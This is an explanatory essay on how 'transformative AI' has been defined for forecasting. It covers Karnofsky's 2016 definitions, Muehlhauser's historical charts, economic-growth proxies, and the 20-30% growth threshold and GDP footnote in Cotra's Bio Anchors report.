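# Defining "Transformative AI" for Forecasting

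## What is "transformative AI", and why was the term introduced?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. The term describes the size of the effect and leaves open how the AI would work, how closely it would resemble a human mind, and whether it would be one program or thousands. Forecasters use it to name the event whose date they are trying to estimate, and some charitable funders use the estimates to decide what to pay for.

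Holden Karnofsky set out the definition for Open Philanthropy in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The grantmaking organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was planning to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. According to *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, it has funded dozens of projects on AI safety and on "navigating transformative AI" over ten years. The phrase has also spread beyond AI safety. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient Giving call for work on global health "in an Era of Transformative AI".

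### A funder's yardstick

Karnofsky started from how Open Philanthropy compared causes, which was by how many people a problem affects and how deeply. Because Open Philanthropy was willing to back long shots, it also considered the largest effect anyone could imagine, even an unlikely one. For changes in US policy, the extreme cases came to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. For anything larger, Karnofsky proposed a cruder test, which was to list the most significant developments in history and see whether a development in the cause at hand could compare. He expected most causes to fail this test but thought AI could pass it. He had in mind the adoption of farming and the industrial revolution, which he believed had permanently changed the nature of civilisation.

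The comparison with the industrial revolution began as a way to rank causes by importance. Karnofsky also estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years, and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%. But he wrote that there was no solid basis for estimating the likelihood.

That forecast depended partly on the breadth of the term. Karnofsky based his view in part on there being many paths to transformative AI, some of which do not require copying most of what a human brain does. Including more paths in a definition can raise the probability that one of them succeeds by a given year, but cannot lower it. He also used, with major reservations, a survey by Müller and Bostrom in which AI researchers gave dates for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a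 typical person. For a 10% chance, the median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky regarded transformative AI as mostly a lower bar, so he could treat those dates as rough upper limits on his own 10% date, whereas the survey would have been less informative about a narrower concept.

Five years later Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, described the term's history more informally on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. She said discussions of advanced AI kept raising side questions, such as whether it would have feelings, whether it could love, and whether it would be a single unified program or spread through the economy as the industrial revolution was. Open Philanthropy wanted to discuss what could be "really intensely good or intensely bad" in AI progress without first settling these questions, and a definition based on impact allowed that.

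Cotra also explained why the organisation cared about when transformative AI would arrive. If there was a good case that it might arrive within 10 to 20 years, the organisation could make fairly specific bets, because it would have a decent chance of knowing which institutions would build the AI and by what methods. If transformative AI was plausible only in 40 to 80 years, slower and broader work, such as programmes for high-school students, would become more attractive, and the people worth talking to would be the parents of the eventual researchers.

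### The two definitions of 2016

Karnofsky's short definition, which he called rough and conceptual, covers any AI that sets off a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". His detailed definition was meant to show what he would and would not include. An AI system meets it by fitting any one of three descriptions.

One of Karnofsky's descriptions concerns AI that can do the work of scientists. The systems must be able to perform every necessary function of human researchers, without human help, in developing some other technology, and that technology must eventually be widely credited as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. The AI must be able to do the research alone but need not actually do so, and Karnofsky thought humans and AI might well make faster progress together. He specified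 the ability to do unaided research to clearly distinguish such systems from the AI of 2016, which could at most assist researchers.

Another description is of AI that can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up more than half of the world's full-time jobs, more than half of its total wages, or both. This description comes closest to something a statistician could check. Fixing the year keeps the threshold constant. People whose jobs are automated tend to find other work, so a definition based on current jobs would keep getting harder to meet. The choice between jobs and wages also matters. Many people do physical work for low pay, so AI that did only well-paid desk work could reach half of the world's wages well before half of its jobs.

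The remaining description covers AI-centred technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that becomes advanced enough to be the main driver of a transition of the required size. Karnofsky separated this from the case of AI scientists because here the AI is itself the technology that changes the world, rather than the inventor of that technology.

He pointed out that neither definition strictly implies the other, though he thought anything that met the detailed one would quite likely meet the short one. The detailed definition's descriptions of AI scientists and AI-centric technology already include the required transition, but its description of ordinary work does not. AI that could do most jobs at a competitive price would satisfy that description as soon as it was built, even if governments then banned its use and daily life went on as before. Conversely, if AI tools made human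 scientists so productive that an industrial revolution followed, while the scientists still ran the experiments, the tools would clearly meet the short definition. They would not meet the description of AI scientists, which requires that the AI could manage alone, and it is unclear whether they would count as "AI-centric technology".

Karnofsky himself said that the detailed definition was far from precise. In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) reported that most people who came across the short definition misunderstood what the organisation meant, and said this was understandable.

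### Effect and ability

The term "transformative AI" describes AI by its impact on society, while most other names for advanced AI describe what a system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly any mental task a human can. Superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review covering 101 definitions of 69 terms, classifies AGI as a term for the form an AI system takes and transformative AI as a term for its impact on society. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Transformative AI* draws the same contrast and lists the economy, state power and international security as areas transformative AI would affect.

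The two kinds of definition can disagree about the same machine. Karnofsky imagined AI that reads the scientific literature, generates hypotheses and designs experiments to test them, and so speeds up technology as much as the industrial revolution did. Such a system might be useless at negotiating a contract or comforting a child. It would be transformative without being AGI. For the opposite case, imagine a program that matches a person at every intellectual task but costs a million dollars an hour to run. It is AGI by any ordinary reading, and it would leave most of the economy alone until the price fell. (Karnofsky's condition about cost, in his description of ordinary work, excludes exactly this machine.)

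Karnofsky wanted the term to cover the narrow but powerful cases partly because including them affected his forecast, as described above. He also thought their risks and benefits might deserve a funder's attention even if they differed from those of a superintelligence.

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* notes that if transformative AI is defined by its effects, people may be able to tell that a system was transformative only after it has spread through the economy. This is a problem for regulators, who need to know in advance which systems a rule covers. It is a smaller problem for forecasters, who can wait to learn whether a system was transformative, provided that this eventually becomes clear.

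In Karnofsky's detailed definition, the description of ordinary work is only a test of ability, while the description of AI scientists combines an ability with a historical outcome. A forecaster who quotes "the 2016 definition" could therefore mean the year AI becomes able to do most jobs or the year the world has visibly changed, and there is no reason to expect these to be the same year.

### Resolution criteria and proxies

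Forecasters who want to check their predictions write resolution criteria, the rules for judging later whether the predicted event happened. Good criteria let two strangers who read them afterward reach the same verdict. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives "Will Waymo expand to London?" as an example of a question without them. Waymo runs driverless taxis, and "expand" might mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, which could come months apart.

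Metaculus is a website where volunteers publish and score forecasts. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to define their terms, plan for edge cases, leave little room for discretion, and name a fallback in case a data source disappears. The guidelines also recommend a test, which they credit to the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, that a question passes if a clairvoyant who can see the whole future could give it a definite answer. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would still have to decide what counts as decline. The guidelines recommend breaking it into several questions that pass, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual GDP rankings before 2050.

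"Will transformative AI arrive before 2036?" fails in the same way. The clairvoyant could see every factory, laboratory and government in 2036 and still not know whether the change was "comparable" to the industrial revolution. Karnofsky never claimed that his definition would settle this. He wrote that the detailed definition should help a person imagine how they might decide the matter "by their own judgment". That standard is reasonable for a funder explaining its thinking, but much too loose for a scored question.

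Even wording that seems clear can turn out to be ambiguous. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Juan Gil, 2021) describes a 2016 bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell a dish made mainly of cultured meat for under $100. When it was time to settle the bet, the two sides could not tell what counted as "regularly", as a "restaurant" or even as selling, since one candidate was a test kitchen that at first gave its food away. They brought in an arbiter, who made a ruling but remained unsure of it.

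Gil distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from misalignment, where the rules are clear but don't match what the person asking wanted to know. The betting site Tradesports once offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. Its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the department declined to confirm the details for national security reasons, so the contract paid out as if there had been no launch.

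The department's confirmation was a proxy, something people can check in place of the thing they care about. Gil thinks proxies are fine as long as they carry substantial information about the real target, but he warns that this is harder to judge over longer time horizons.

Filan suggested to Cotra that a definition which ignores what the program looks like, or even what it does, might not be concrete enough. She agreed that this was a drawback, and said that she and her colleagues used more specific pictures in their internal reasoning. Her forecast therefore needed a proxy, and she estimated when somebody could afford the computation to train a single AI model whose copies, in use everywhere, would bring about the transition. She knew that the transition could come earlier, through a collection of specialised systems, or later, if a shortage of suitable training data caused delays after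 the computation became affordable.

### Economic growth as a measure

The most common proxy for the effect itself is economic growth. Tim Callen's *Gross Domestic Product* defines gross domestic product (GDP) as the monetary value of the final goods and services that a country produces in a given period, usually a quarter or a year. Counting only final goods avoids double counting, since the price of a loaf of bread already includes the flour used to make it. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation, so that different years can be compared. Gross world product (GWP) is the same measure for the whole world. Both GDP and GWP omit unpaid work, such as baking bread for one's own family.

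The growth rate is the percentage by which real output rises in a year. Forecasters of transformative AI often convert it into a doubling time, the number of years an economy needs to double at that rate. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*t*. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2.5% a year, *g* is 0.025 and the doubling time is about 28 years. At 20% a year it is 3.8 years. A child born into the slower economy would see it double about once before turning 30, and one born into the faster economy would see it double more than seven times, which makes it over 200 times as large.

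Cotra told Filan that her working definition of "transformative" was growth ten times faster than today's, which would cut the world economy's doubling time from 25 years to two and a half. Actual growth is close to her present-day figure. The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026) gives the International Monetary Fund's October figures as 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027. At 3.1%, the world economy doubles in a little under 23 years.

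A percentage threshold for growth is mostly unambiguous, but world growth depends on how countries are weighted. Callen notes that the IMF weights each country by its share of world output at purchasing-power exchange rates, which adjust for price differences, such as a haircut costing less in Bishkek than in New York. This method gives poorer countries more weight than market exchange rates do. Suppose the world consists of a rich country with an output of 80 that grows at 2% and a poor country with an output of 20 that grows at 6%. World growth is then 2.8%. If the purchasing-power adjustment doubles the poor country's output to 40, world growth becomes 3.3%, and the doubling time drops from 25 years to 21, although neither country has produced more. Resolution criteria based on world growth therefore have to specify whose figures to use and at which exchange rates.

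## How large a change is "comparable to the Industrial Revolution"?

The 2016 definition uses a historical comparison without a growth threshold, and people interpret it very differently. Muehlhauser suspected that many people who misunderstood the term were thinking of the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for the changes that AI and other new technologies may bring. In his experience, people who use that label usually mean something much smaller than Open Philanthropy did. Open Philanthropy was comparing AI with the first industrial revolution, which Muehlhauser thought was far larger than the others.

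Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power across recorded history to show how large a change the Industrial Revolution was. *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* explains how he built them and describes the work as a personal project that doesn't represent Open Philanthropy's position.

### Six measures from 1000 BCE to 2000

Muehlhauser listed the aspects of life that seemed most fundamental to him, then looked for figures going back to about 1000 BCE. He had to drop happiness and social life, because researchers have only measured them recently, and was left with six measures.

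| Measure | What it stands for | How Muehlhauser built the long-run line |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | Physical health | Estimates for recent centuries; before those, a slowly rising line between 25 and 30 years |
| GDP per head | Economic well-being | The economist Bradford DeLong's 1998 estimates, in 1990 international dollars |
| Share of people in extreme poverty | Economic well-being | Estimates from 1820 onward of the share living on less than a dollar a day, adjusted for living costs; before 1820, a line with nearly everyone in extreme poverty |
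| Energy capture | Power to get things done | The historian Ian Morris's estimates of the food, fuel and raw materials each person used per day, in kilocalories |
| War-making capacity | Technology | Morris's scores for the relative strength of armies in different centuries |
| Share of people living in a democracy | Political freedom | Polity IV, a dataset that rates governments from 1800 onward; zero before 1800 |

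Muehlhauser defended war-making capacity, an odd measure of well-being, by arguing that a society able to fly bombs across the world in hours can also fly people and goods, and that one able to mass-produce chemical weapons can probably make fertiliser and penicillin. Good evidence about war also survives from most periods, partly because armies kept records and many peoples buried men with their weapons.

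All six measures improve sharply soon after 1800. DeLong estimates that world GDP per head stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then reached $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Average life expectancy may have varied by about five years over the pre-industrial period, and its peak since then is about 36 years higher. For comparison, Muehlhauser cites an estimate that a universal cure for cancer would add 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States.

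The chart is less reliable before 1800 than after. Muehlhauser drew the early life expectancy and poverty lines himself to match what historians generally believe, and the democracy line is at zero before 1800 because Polity IV has no earlier ratings. Morris's two series cover only the leading regions of the East and West at each date, and Muehlhauser guessed that a worldwide energy curve would bend somewhat less. DeLong's series rises and falls before 1800, but these changes are too small to see on a chart that extends to $6,539. On that scale, a doubling from $100 to $200 takes up about 1.5% of the height, while a doubling from $3,000 to $6,000 takes up nearly half. The chart is therefore good evidence that people gained an enormous amount after 1800, but it doesn't reliably show how fast earlier economies grew in proportion to their size.

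It also covers too long a period to show what industrialisation was like for the people who lived through its first decades. A 2022 post on the London School of Economics' blog notes that in early industrial England, rising material living standards did not always bring better health or shorter working hours.

### Plagues, wars and later revolutions

Muehlhauser then added other major events to the chart. He estimated that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population between 1345 and 1353, the largest share of any catastrophe on his list, yet it left no lasting bend in any of the six lines. The Second World War killed about 2.9% and appears as a small kink in the world population line. He concluded that nothing else in recorded history, good or bad, came close to the change that followed the industrial revolution. The closest candidate is the agricultural revolution, the definition's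 other historical example, but it mostly happened before written records, so there are no comparable figures for it.

A change of this size could also be for the worse. Muehlhauser imagined a "reverse industrial revolution" that returned people to pre-industrial conditions within a century or two. Nothing like that has happened, so he had to guess what might cause it. He said he would start to worry seriously about a catastrophe that killed 15% of the world's population within three decades, a threshold he called somewhat arbitrary. That is roughly four times the combined toll of the First World War and the 1918 influenza pandemic. He added that a global authoritarian government might cause such a reversal without killing nearly so many people.

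He also claimed in his 2019 note that the change after the first industrial revolution was much larger than the changes after the second and third. The chart supports this less well than the claim about the Black Death. The later revolutions happened while the curves were already rising, so the chart cannot separate their effects from those of the first. On DeLong's figures, more than nine-tenths of the increase in GDP per head between 1800 and 2000 came after 1900. Crediting all of that increase to the first revolution means treating electricity, antibiotics and computers as its consequences. Muehlhauser assumed, for convenience, that the industrial revolution was the main cause of the changes he charted, but wrote that this was "quite plausibly wrong, and certainly hard to prove".

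### Does existing software already qualify?

In 2021 a critic pointed out to Karnofsky that the world economy nearly tripled during the Industrial Revolution (about 1760 to 1840, by some datings) but grew about thirtyfold between 1940 and 2020, also 80 years. If the Industrial Revolution sets the standard, the computer age has arguably met it already, and its software may count as transformative AI. Karnofsky replied that the term was indeed quite vague and that he would not give it to superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction), but that he had not seen a better way of pointing at what he meant.

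Both of the critic's figures look somewhat high. For the earlier period, DeLong's estimates have GDP per head rising from no more than $200 in 1800 to $300 in 1850, with little movement before that. Suppose that output per head rose by about half between 1760 and 1840, and that world population also grew by about half. Total output then grew by a factor of

1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 2.25

which is well short of three.

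For the later period, Magnus Vinding's *Two contrasting models of intelligence and future growth* has figures based on World Bank data from 1960 and on DeLong before that. Vinding counts roughly three doublings of the world economy since 1960, which is an eightfold increase, and gives average growth of over 5.5% a year for 1950–1970. Taking 5.5% for the 1950s, the growth since 1950 comes to

1.055^10 × 2^3 ≈ 1.7 × 8 ≈ 14

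For the economy to have grown thirtyfold since 1940, it would have had to more than double in the 1940s, growing about 8% a year in a decade that included most of World War II. The critic also cited DeLong's estimates that it tripled between 1940 and 1965. Combining that with Vinding's figures for the years since 1965 gives about a nineteenfold increase over the 80 years.

Other data could still show a thirtyfold increase. China and India grew quickly from a low base, so a series that gives poorer countries more weight would probably show more growth. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure, because even nineteenfold growth is far more than twofold or threefold growth.

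### Total change, speed and break from trend

Whether the computer age was "comparable" to the Industrial Revolution depends on whether one compares the total amount of change, the speed of change, or the size of the break from the previous trend.

If one compares total change over equal periods of 80 years, the computer age easily qualifies. The result is different if one credits the industrial revolution with everything that followed it, as on Muehlhauser's chart. By 2000, GDP per head was over 30 times its level in 1800. Since 1950, world output has grown about fourteenfold while the population has roughly tripled, so output per head has risen less than fivefold. But the computer age has had much less time, and its gains up to 2000 are also part of the thirtyfold rise. A comparison of total change therefore depends on when one stops counting, which the phrase "comparable to the industrial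 revolution" doesn't specify.

The computer age also qualifies on speed. Growth of 2.25 times over 80 years, as in 1760–1840, is about 1% a year, and even a tripling is only 1.4%. The computer age's nineteenfold growth over the same length of time is nearly 4% a year. But this standard is useless for forecasting because ordinary modern growth meets it. At 3% a year, roughly the average that Vinding gives for the 2010s, the world economy would match the growth of 1760–1840 about every 27 years, even if AI never improved further.

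The two periods differ in how far growth departed from the previous trend. Using DeLong's estimates, Vinding counts about three doublings of the world economy between 600 BC and 1715, or one every 770 years or so. That is growth of about 0.09% a year, so growth of 1% to 1.4% during the Industrial Revolution was 11 to 15 times faster than the long-run average before it.

Computers did not bring a similar rise in growth. World economic growth averaged above 5% a year in the 1960s, before the first microprocessor was released in 1971, and had fallen to around 3% by the 2010s, when computers were in use almost everywhere. Vinding argues that a decline over three doublings of the economy has no historical precedent. A commenter on his essay replied that much of the fall comes from slower population growth, but agreed that growth per person in developed countries has also fallen. Vinding treats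 the decline as only weak evidence against a future explosion in growth. It is stronger evidence that computers have not already caused one. They may have kept growth from falling further, but that would not be a break like the one around 1800.

Of the three readings, the break from trend most clearly includes the Industrial Revolution and excludes existing software. It also fits Muehlhauser's description of a "trajectory change" in his six measures. Cotra's threshold of growth ten times faster than today's is a numerical version of the same idea.

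A standard based on ratios, however, becomes harder to meet as the starting rate rises. Tenfold faster growth is still under 1% a year if the starting rate is 0.09%, which would seem like stagnation now, but it is 30% if the starting rate is 3%. If AI caused world output to triple in ten years, the world would grow more in that decade than it did between 1760 and 1840, and people living through it would probably call it a revolution. But that is growth of 11.6% a year, less than four times the present rate. Partly because of such ambiguities, *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) proposed several levels of transformation instead of one.

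### How much must be due to AI?

Under the 2016 definition, AI has to "precipitate" the transition, so two forecasters could agree that a transition had happened but disagree about whether AI had precipitated it.

Steam power is the technology people most associate with the Industrial Revolution. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* reports that the steam engine added 0.2% a year to productivity growth for 20 years, and then 0.38% a year for another 20 years in the mid-19th century. Compounded, these gains raised productivity by about 12% over the 40 years. If a technology had to account directly for most of the growth in a transition to count as transformative, steam would not qualify, even though the Industrial Revolution is the benchmark.

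AI could contribute far more to growth than steam did, and people could still dispute whether the change was comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Inference Magazine expects AI to add between 3 and 9 percentage points to annual economic growth in the near future. Even the lower figure is about eight times what steam contributed in its stronger period. But adding 9 percentage points to world growth of 3% would make growth only four times as fast, well short of Cotra's threshold.

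A weaker requirement is that the transition would not have happened without the technology. Steam might pass this test, but so might many other factors. Muehlhauser notes that historians disagree about which factors were jointly needed for the industrial revolution, but seem to agree that it took several. Heron of Alexandria built a working steam engine in the ancient world, but no industrial revolution followed, presumably because other conditions were missing. Existing software might also pass. Karnofsky's critic argued that the economy could not have grown as much over the past 80 years without software, even though software was only one of many causes. The same is surely true of electricity and oil.

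Karnofsky's "main driver" test for AI scientists falls between these two standards. It depends on what people eventually credit as the main driver, which may stay in dispute. Historians still disagree about the causes of the Industrial Revolution two centuries later.

Economic statistics would not necessarily settle the argument either. Economists often divide growth into parts using the equation

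growth of output = *a* × growth of capital + (1 − *a*) × growth of labour + growth of productivity

where capital means machines, buildings and equipment, and *a* is the share of income that goes to their owners. Suppose AI learns to design and run factories, investors rush to build them, and the stock of capital grows by 30% a year. If *a* is 0.4, the equation attributes 12 percentage points of growth to capital. An economist could fairly call this an investment boom, although there would have been no boom without AI. The critic raised a similar case, in which world growth rises tenfold while software remains the same share of the economy as before. The software might be essential to the faster growth, or it might simply have grown along with everything else.

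The date when transformative AI arrives can also be ambiguous. *If you're forecasting AI progress or asking someone about their timelines* gives the example of AI in 2025 that would take ten years to cause an industrial-scale transition if progress stopped there, and AI in 2026 that would take only one year. The 2026 AI precipitates the transition, but the 2025 AI could eventually have done so too. If both count, transformative AI arrived in 2025, even though later systems caused the transition. The essay adds that some forecasters believe current AI would be transformative eventually, so under some definitions they must think transformative AI already exists. Whether a system qualifies also depends on the world around it. The same program might precipitate a transition in a country with plenty of spare electricity and permissive laws, but not in one without them.

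Earlier technologies spread so slowly that forecasting their economic effects rather than their arrival could change the predicted date by decades. According to Inference Magazine, the first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of horsepower in the American economy until 1920, and its largest effects on productivity took 40 years to appear. A forecaster in 1880 who predicted "transformative electricity within five years" would have been right about when the technology would arrive but decades too early about its main economic effects.

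Open Philanthropy's forecast was closer to the first kind. Muehlhauser explained in a footnote that the organisation saw a decent chance that AI developments would more or less "lock in" the full impact of AI within the next few decades, though it did not necessarily expect the full impact itself in that time. Similarly, the eventual effects of the industrial revolution may have been essentially guaranteed by 1810. On DeLong's estimates, GDP per head in 1800 was still within the range it had occupied since antiquity, and it had reached only $300 by 1850. An economist in 1810 with perfect statistics would have had very little evidence that a transition was under way, let alone that it was already guaranteed.

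## How does the Bio Anchors report define the term, and what does its footnote on GDP allow?

Cotra (2020) quantified the comparison with the Industrial Revolution in the draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra described the report, which runs to more than 200 pages, as a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, and asked people not to share single charts from it widely. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, judged in its 2022 guide *Grokking bioanchors* that the report had probably influenced many AI safety researchers, but that few people had read all of it. Many people who quote the forecast have therefore probably never seen the definition behind it.

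### From "as profound" to 20–30% a year

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that changes the course of the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution. She adapted this from Karnofsky's 2016 definition, but left out the agricultural revolution and replaced "AI" with "software". She uses "software" to mean a computer program or a collection of programs, so a thousand specialised tools would qualify if together they had the required impact.

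The word "collection" makes the arrival date harder to determine. If payroll systems, chip-design tools and laboratory robots' control programs jointly bring about the change, there may be no day on which the decisive program appeared. The word also sets no limit on size. Someone could treat all the software in the world as one collection, and the definition would then describe a state of the economy more than an invention.

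Cotra next asks how large an impact would be as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Her answer is that gross world product grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, which is a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, transformative AI is software that makes the world economy grow ten times faster than it does now. The present rate is 2–3% a year, so the threshold is 20–30%. Over four years, growth at the two ends of that range multiplies output by

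1.2^4 ≈ 2.07

1.3^4 ≈ 2.86

This is why Cotra writes that if someone develops transformative AI in year Y, the world economy will more than double by year Y + 4. At 2–3% a year, it would grow by 8–13% in four years. She calls the standard very extreme and notes that most economists consider even 6% world growth implausible in this century. The version she gave Filan is slightly more extreme, because the economy would have to grow 32% a year to double every two and a half years.

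The four-year doubling only follows if growth jumps to at least 20% at once. If growth instead climbs in even steps from 3%, reaching 20% in the fourth year, output grows by about 66% over the four years and has still not quite doubled by the end of the fifth.

Cotra's analogy also doesn't account for how long the first acceleration took. By her figures, growth took about 150 years to rise from 0.1% to 1%. At that pace, a second tenfold acceleration starting from 3% in 2020 would reach 30% in about 2170. Cotra based the size of the acceleration on the Industrial Revolution but assumed a far more sudden change, with the economy doubling within four years of an invention.

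### The weakness of the ratio

Open Philanthropy's companion report, *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, examines whether AI could push growth to such rates. The historical ratio is a poor precedent for 30% growth because it starts from a growth rate near zero.

The threshold is sensitive to small errors in the estimate of growth before 1700, because that estimate is so low. If growth was 0.05% a year, the acceleration was twentyfold and the matching threshold today would be 40–60%. If it was 0.2%, the acceleration was fivefold and the threshold would be 10–15%. Nobody can measure annual growth in medieval world output to within a tenth of a percentage point, so the evidence doesn't single out 20–30%.

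Measuring the change in percentage points gives a very different result. Growth rose by 0.9 points between 1700 and 1850. The same rise today would take growth from 3% to 3.9%, which is good by recent standards but not explosive. Going from 3% to 30% would take a rise of 27 points, thirty times the earlier one. Economies may also run into limits at 30% that don't arise at 1%, such as how fast people can put up buildings or train electricians, and a rise from almost nothing to 1% is weak evidence about those limits.

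The first of two possible replies is that a definition can set a high threshold without showing that anything could reach it. If 30% growth turns out to be impossible, transformative AI in Cotra's sense will never exist, and a forecaster can assign a probability to that outcome. This reply defends the definition, but it means giving up the claim that history shows such growth is possible.

The other reply is that the case for explosive growth need not come from history. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, Trammell and Korinek (2023) review economists' models of what happens when AI can do essentially all work. They find that automating production alone would dramatically raise growth, because machines could then make more machines, and that this result is robust across the models. At present, a country that builds more factories eventually runs short of people to staff them. If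 machines can both build and staff the factories, that limit disappears. This is a better argument for very fast growth than the ratio is, but it applies to full automation, and "dramatically" is too vague to justify setting the threshold at ten times today's growth rather than five.

The definition therefore works as a stipulation, but it is less convincing as a translation of the phrase "as profound as the Industrial Revolution". Someone could accept the historical comparison and reasonably reject the 20–30% figure.

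### Used everywhere it would be profitable

To meet Cotra's threshold, the software has to bring about the tenfold acceleration, assuming people use it everywhere it would be profitable to do so.

With the condition, Cotra's definition is met when somebody has software that *would* produce the fast growth if people used it fully, rather than when the growth happens. Transformative AI would therefore exist even if governments banned the software, hospitals spent a decade on trials, and world growth stayed at 3%.

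The two are worth separating because a funder who wants to influence how AI turns out has to act before its economic effects appear. Electricity's economic effects took decades to appear.

The drawback is that nobody can directly observe whether software meets this definition. Actual growth of 25%, clearly due to software, would be convincing evidence that transformative AI exists, but growth of 3% would show very little, since a defender could always say that it would have been 25% if people had made full use of the software. Someone would have to model a hypothetical economy to settle the question, and competent economists could easily disagree about the result.

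"Profitable" is also ambiguous. Suppose a manufacturer could save $1 million a year with new software but would first need $5 million of new machinery. The purchase makes sense if the machines last ten years and loans are cheap, but not if they last only four. Laws raise a similar problem. A clinic that would lose its licence for letting software diagnose patients could not profitably use that software. Read literally, the condition would then exclude medicine, and broad enough bans could prevent a program from counting as transformative. Cotra presumably meant to set such obstacles aside, but it is unclear from the wording which ones to ignore.

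The threshold also doesn't specify how long the faster growth must last. Software might double what the existing workforce can produce and then bring no further gains. If the doubling takes four years, it adds about 19% a year to output, and total growth runs at about 22% before it falls back to 3%. The world would be twice as rich, but whether its growth had "accelerated tenfold" depends on whether four years is long enough. Cotra's remarks to Filan suggest that she meant a lasting change. She said that if someone dropped a transformative model into the world of that time, the economy would double within a couple of years "and keep accelerating from there".

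It is easy to drop the condition when restating Cotra's definition. Open Philanthropy gives her meaning as AI that drives gross world product to grow at about 20–30% a year, which, taken literally, requires the growth to happen. A reader who combines this wording with Cotra's dates would expect that growth by 2050, but her own wording only requires software capable of causing it.

In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an extreme scenario in which AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and has "transformative effects". GDP growth reaches 15% a year, enough to double the economy in about five years. That is well short of Cotra's 20% threshold if measured growth is what counts. But workers in the model who lose their jobs to AI have to search for new ones in other occupations, and the AI has automated only part of the cognitive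 work. Whether the AI meets Cotra's definition therefore depends on whether it would have produced 20% growth with full use.

### What the footnote concedes

The deployment condition deals with AI that people don't use, but not with AI that people use as much as they profitably can and that changes the world profoundly without tenfold growth in GDP. Cotra covered this second case in a footnote to the definition.

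In his 2021 exchange with the critic who thought existing software might already qualify, Karnofsky said he liked the Bio Anchors definition and that its footnote allows for AI that is transformative even if GDP does not grow as the definition sets out. By his description, AI can be transformative without tenfold growth. He did not say how far this exception extends, and it can be read in at least two ways.

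On a narrow reading, the footnote addresses a flaw in GDP as a statistic. If AI provided excellent medical advice for free, for instance, GDP would miss most of its value. Economists could then keep the tenfold threshold and apply it to a better measure of output. This would be difficult and contentious, but it would still be measurement, and the footnote would count as a repair to the definition.

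On a broad reading, AI could be transformative even if no measure of output grew ten times faster, for example because it changed who holds power. The definition would then amount to tenfold faster growth or something else as profound as the Industrial Revolution. The second option repeats the 2016 comparison, along with all the disagreements over total change, speed and breaks from trend.

The word "or" also affects the forecast. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance by 2045 of software that could cause tenfold growth, and a further 10% chance of AI that is equally profound in some other way. The probability of transformative AI is then 30% without the broad footnote and 40% with it. Two forecasters who agree about AI progress could therefore differ by ten points if only one of them has read the footnote. The footnote can raise the probability for a given year or leave it unchanged,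 but it cannot lower it.

The broad reading no longer excludes cases that a funder would obviously care about, but it makes the definition vague again, because in those cases someone has to decide without a threshold whether the change was big enough. This was probably the right choice for Open Philanthropy's purposes, since ignoring a permanent dictatorship because GDP was growing at 3% would be a much worse mistake for a funder than using a vague word.

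Karnofsky thought most people could get a pretty good idea of what the definition meant. The critic disagreed, replying that "transformative AI" was hardly clearer than "advanced AI" or "powerful AI". He also found it odd that Karnofsky considered the concept unsuitable for superforecasters, yet presented hundreds of pages of research as an attempt to forecast the year transformative AI would arrive. He suggested that if nobody could say afterwards whether the forecast had come true, it would be better to admit this at the outset.

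A forecast that nobody can score may still be useful, though the critic is right that a warning belongs next to the number. Someone deciding whether to fund a ten-year research programme can learn something from "probably decades away, possibly much sooner" even if the event is vaguely defined, provided that most of the ways it could happen are clear cases. The vagueness is a bigger problem when a forecaster moves from 2052 to 2045, because a slightly different idea of the event could cause a shift of that size.

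### A virtual worker in place of growth

The footnote had a limited effect on Cotra's dates because she did not forecast growth. As Epoch AI explains, her report estimates the year an AI project could obtain the computation needed to train a "transformative model", a single AI model whose many copies would together have the required impact. Cotra considers growth only when judging how capable such a model would have to be.

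To make that judgement, she pictured a virtual human, which she described to Filan as a model that could do the range of things a remote worker does, about as well, as cheaply and as quickly. She did not expect anyone to build exactly this. A real transformative model might be much better than people at some tasks, have gaps elsewhere, and be somewhat less capable overall. She thought a virtual human would be enough for tenfold growth and not much more than was needed, while something much less capable in many ways would not be enough.

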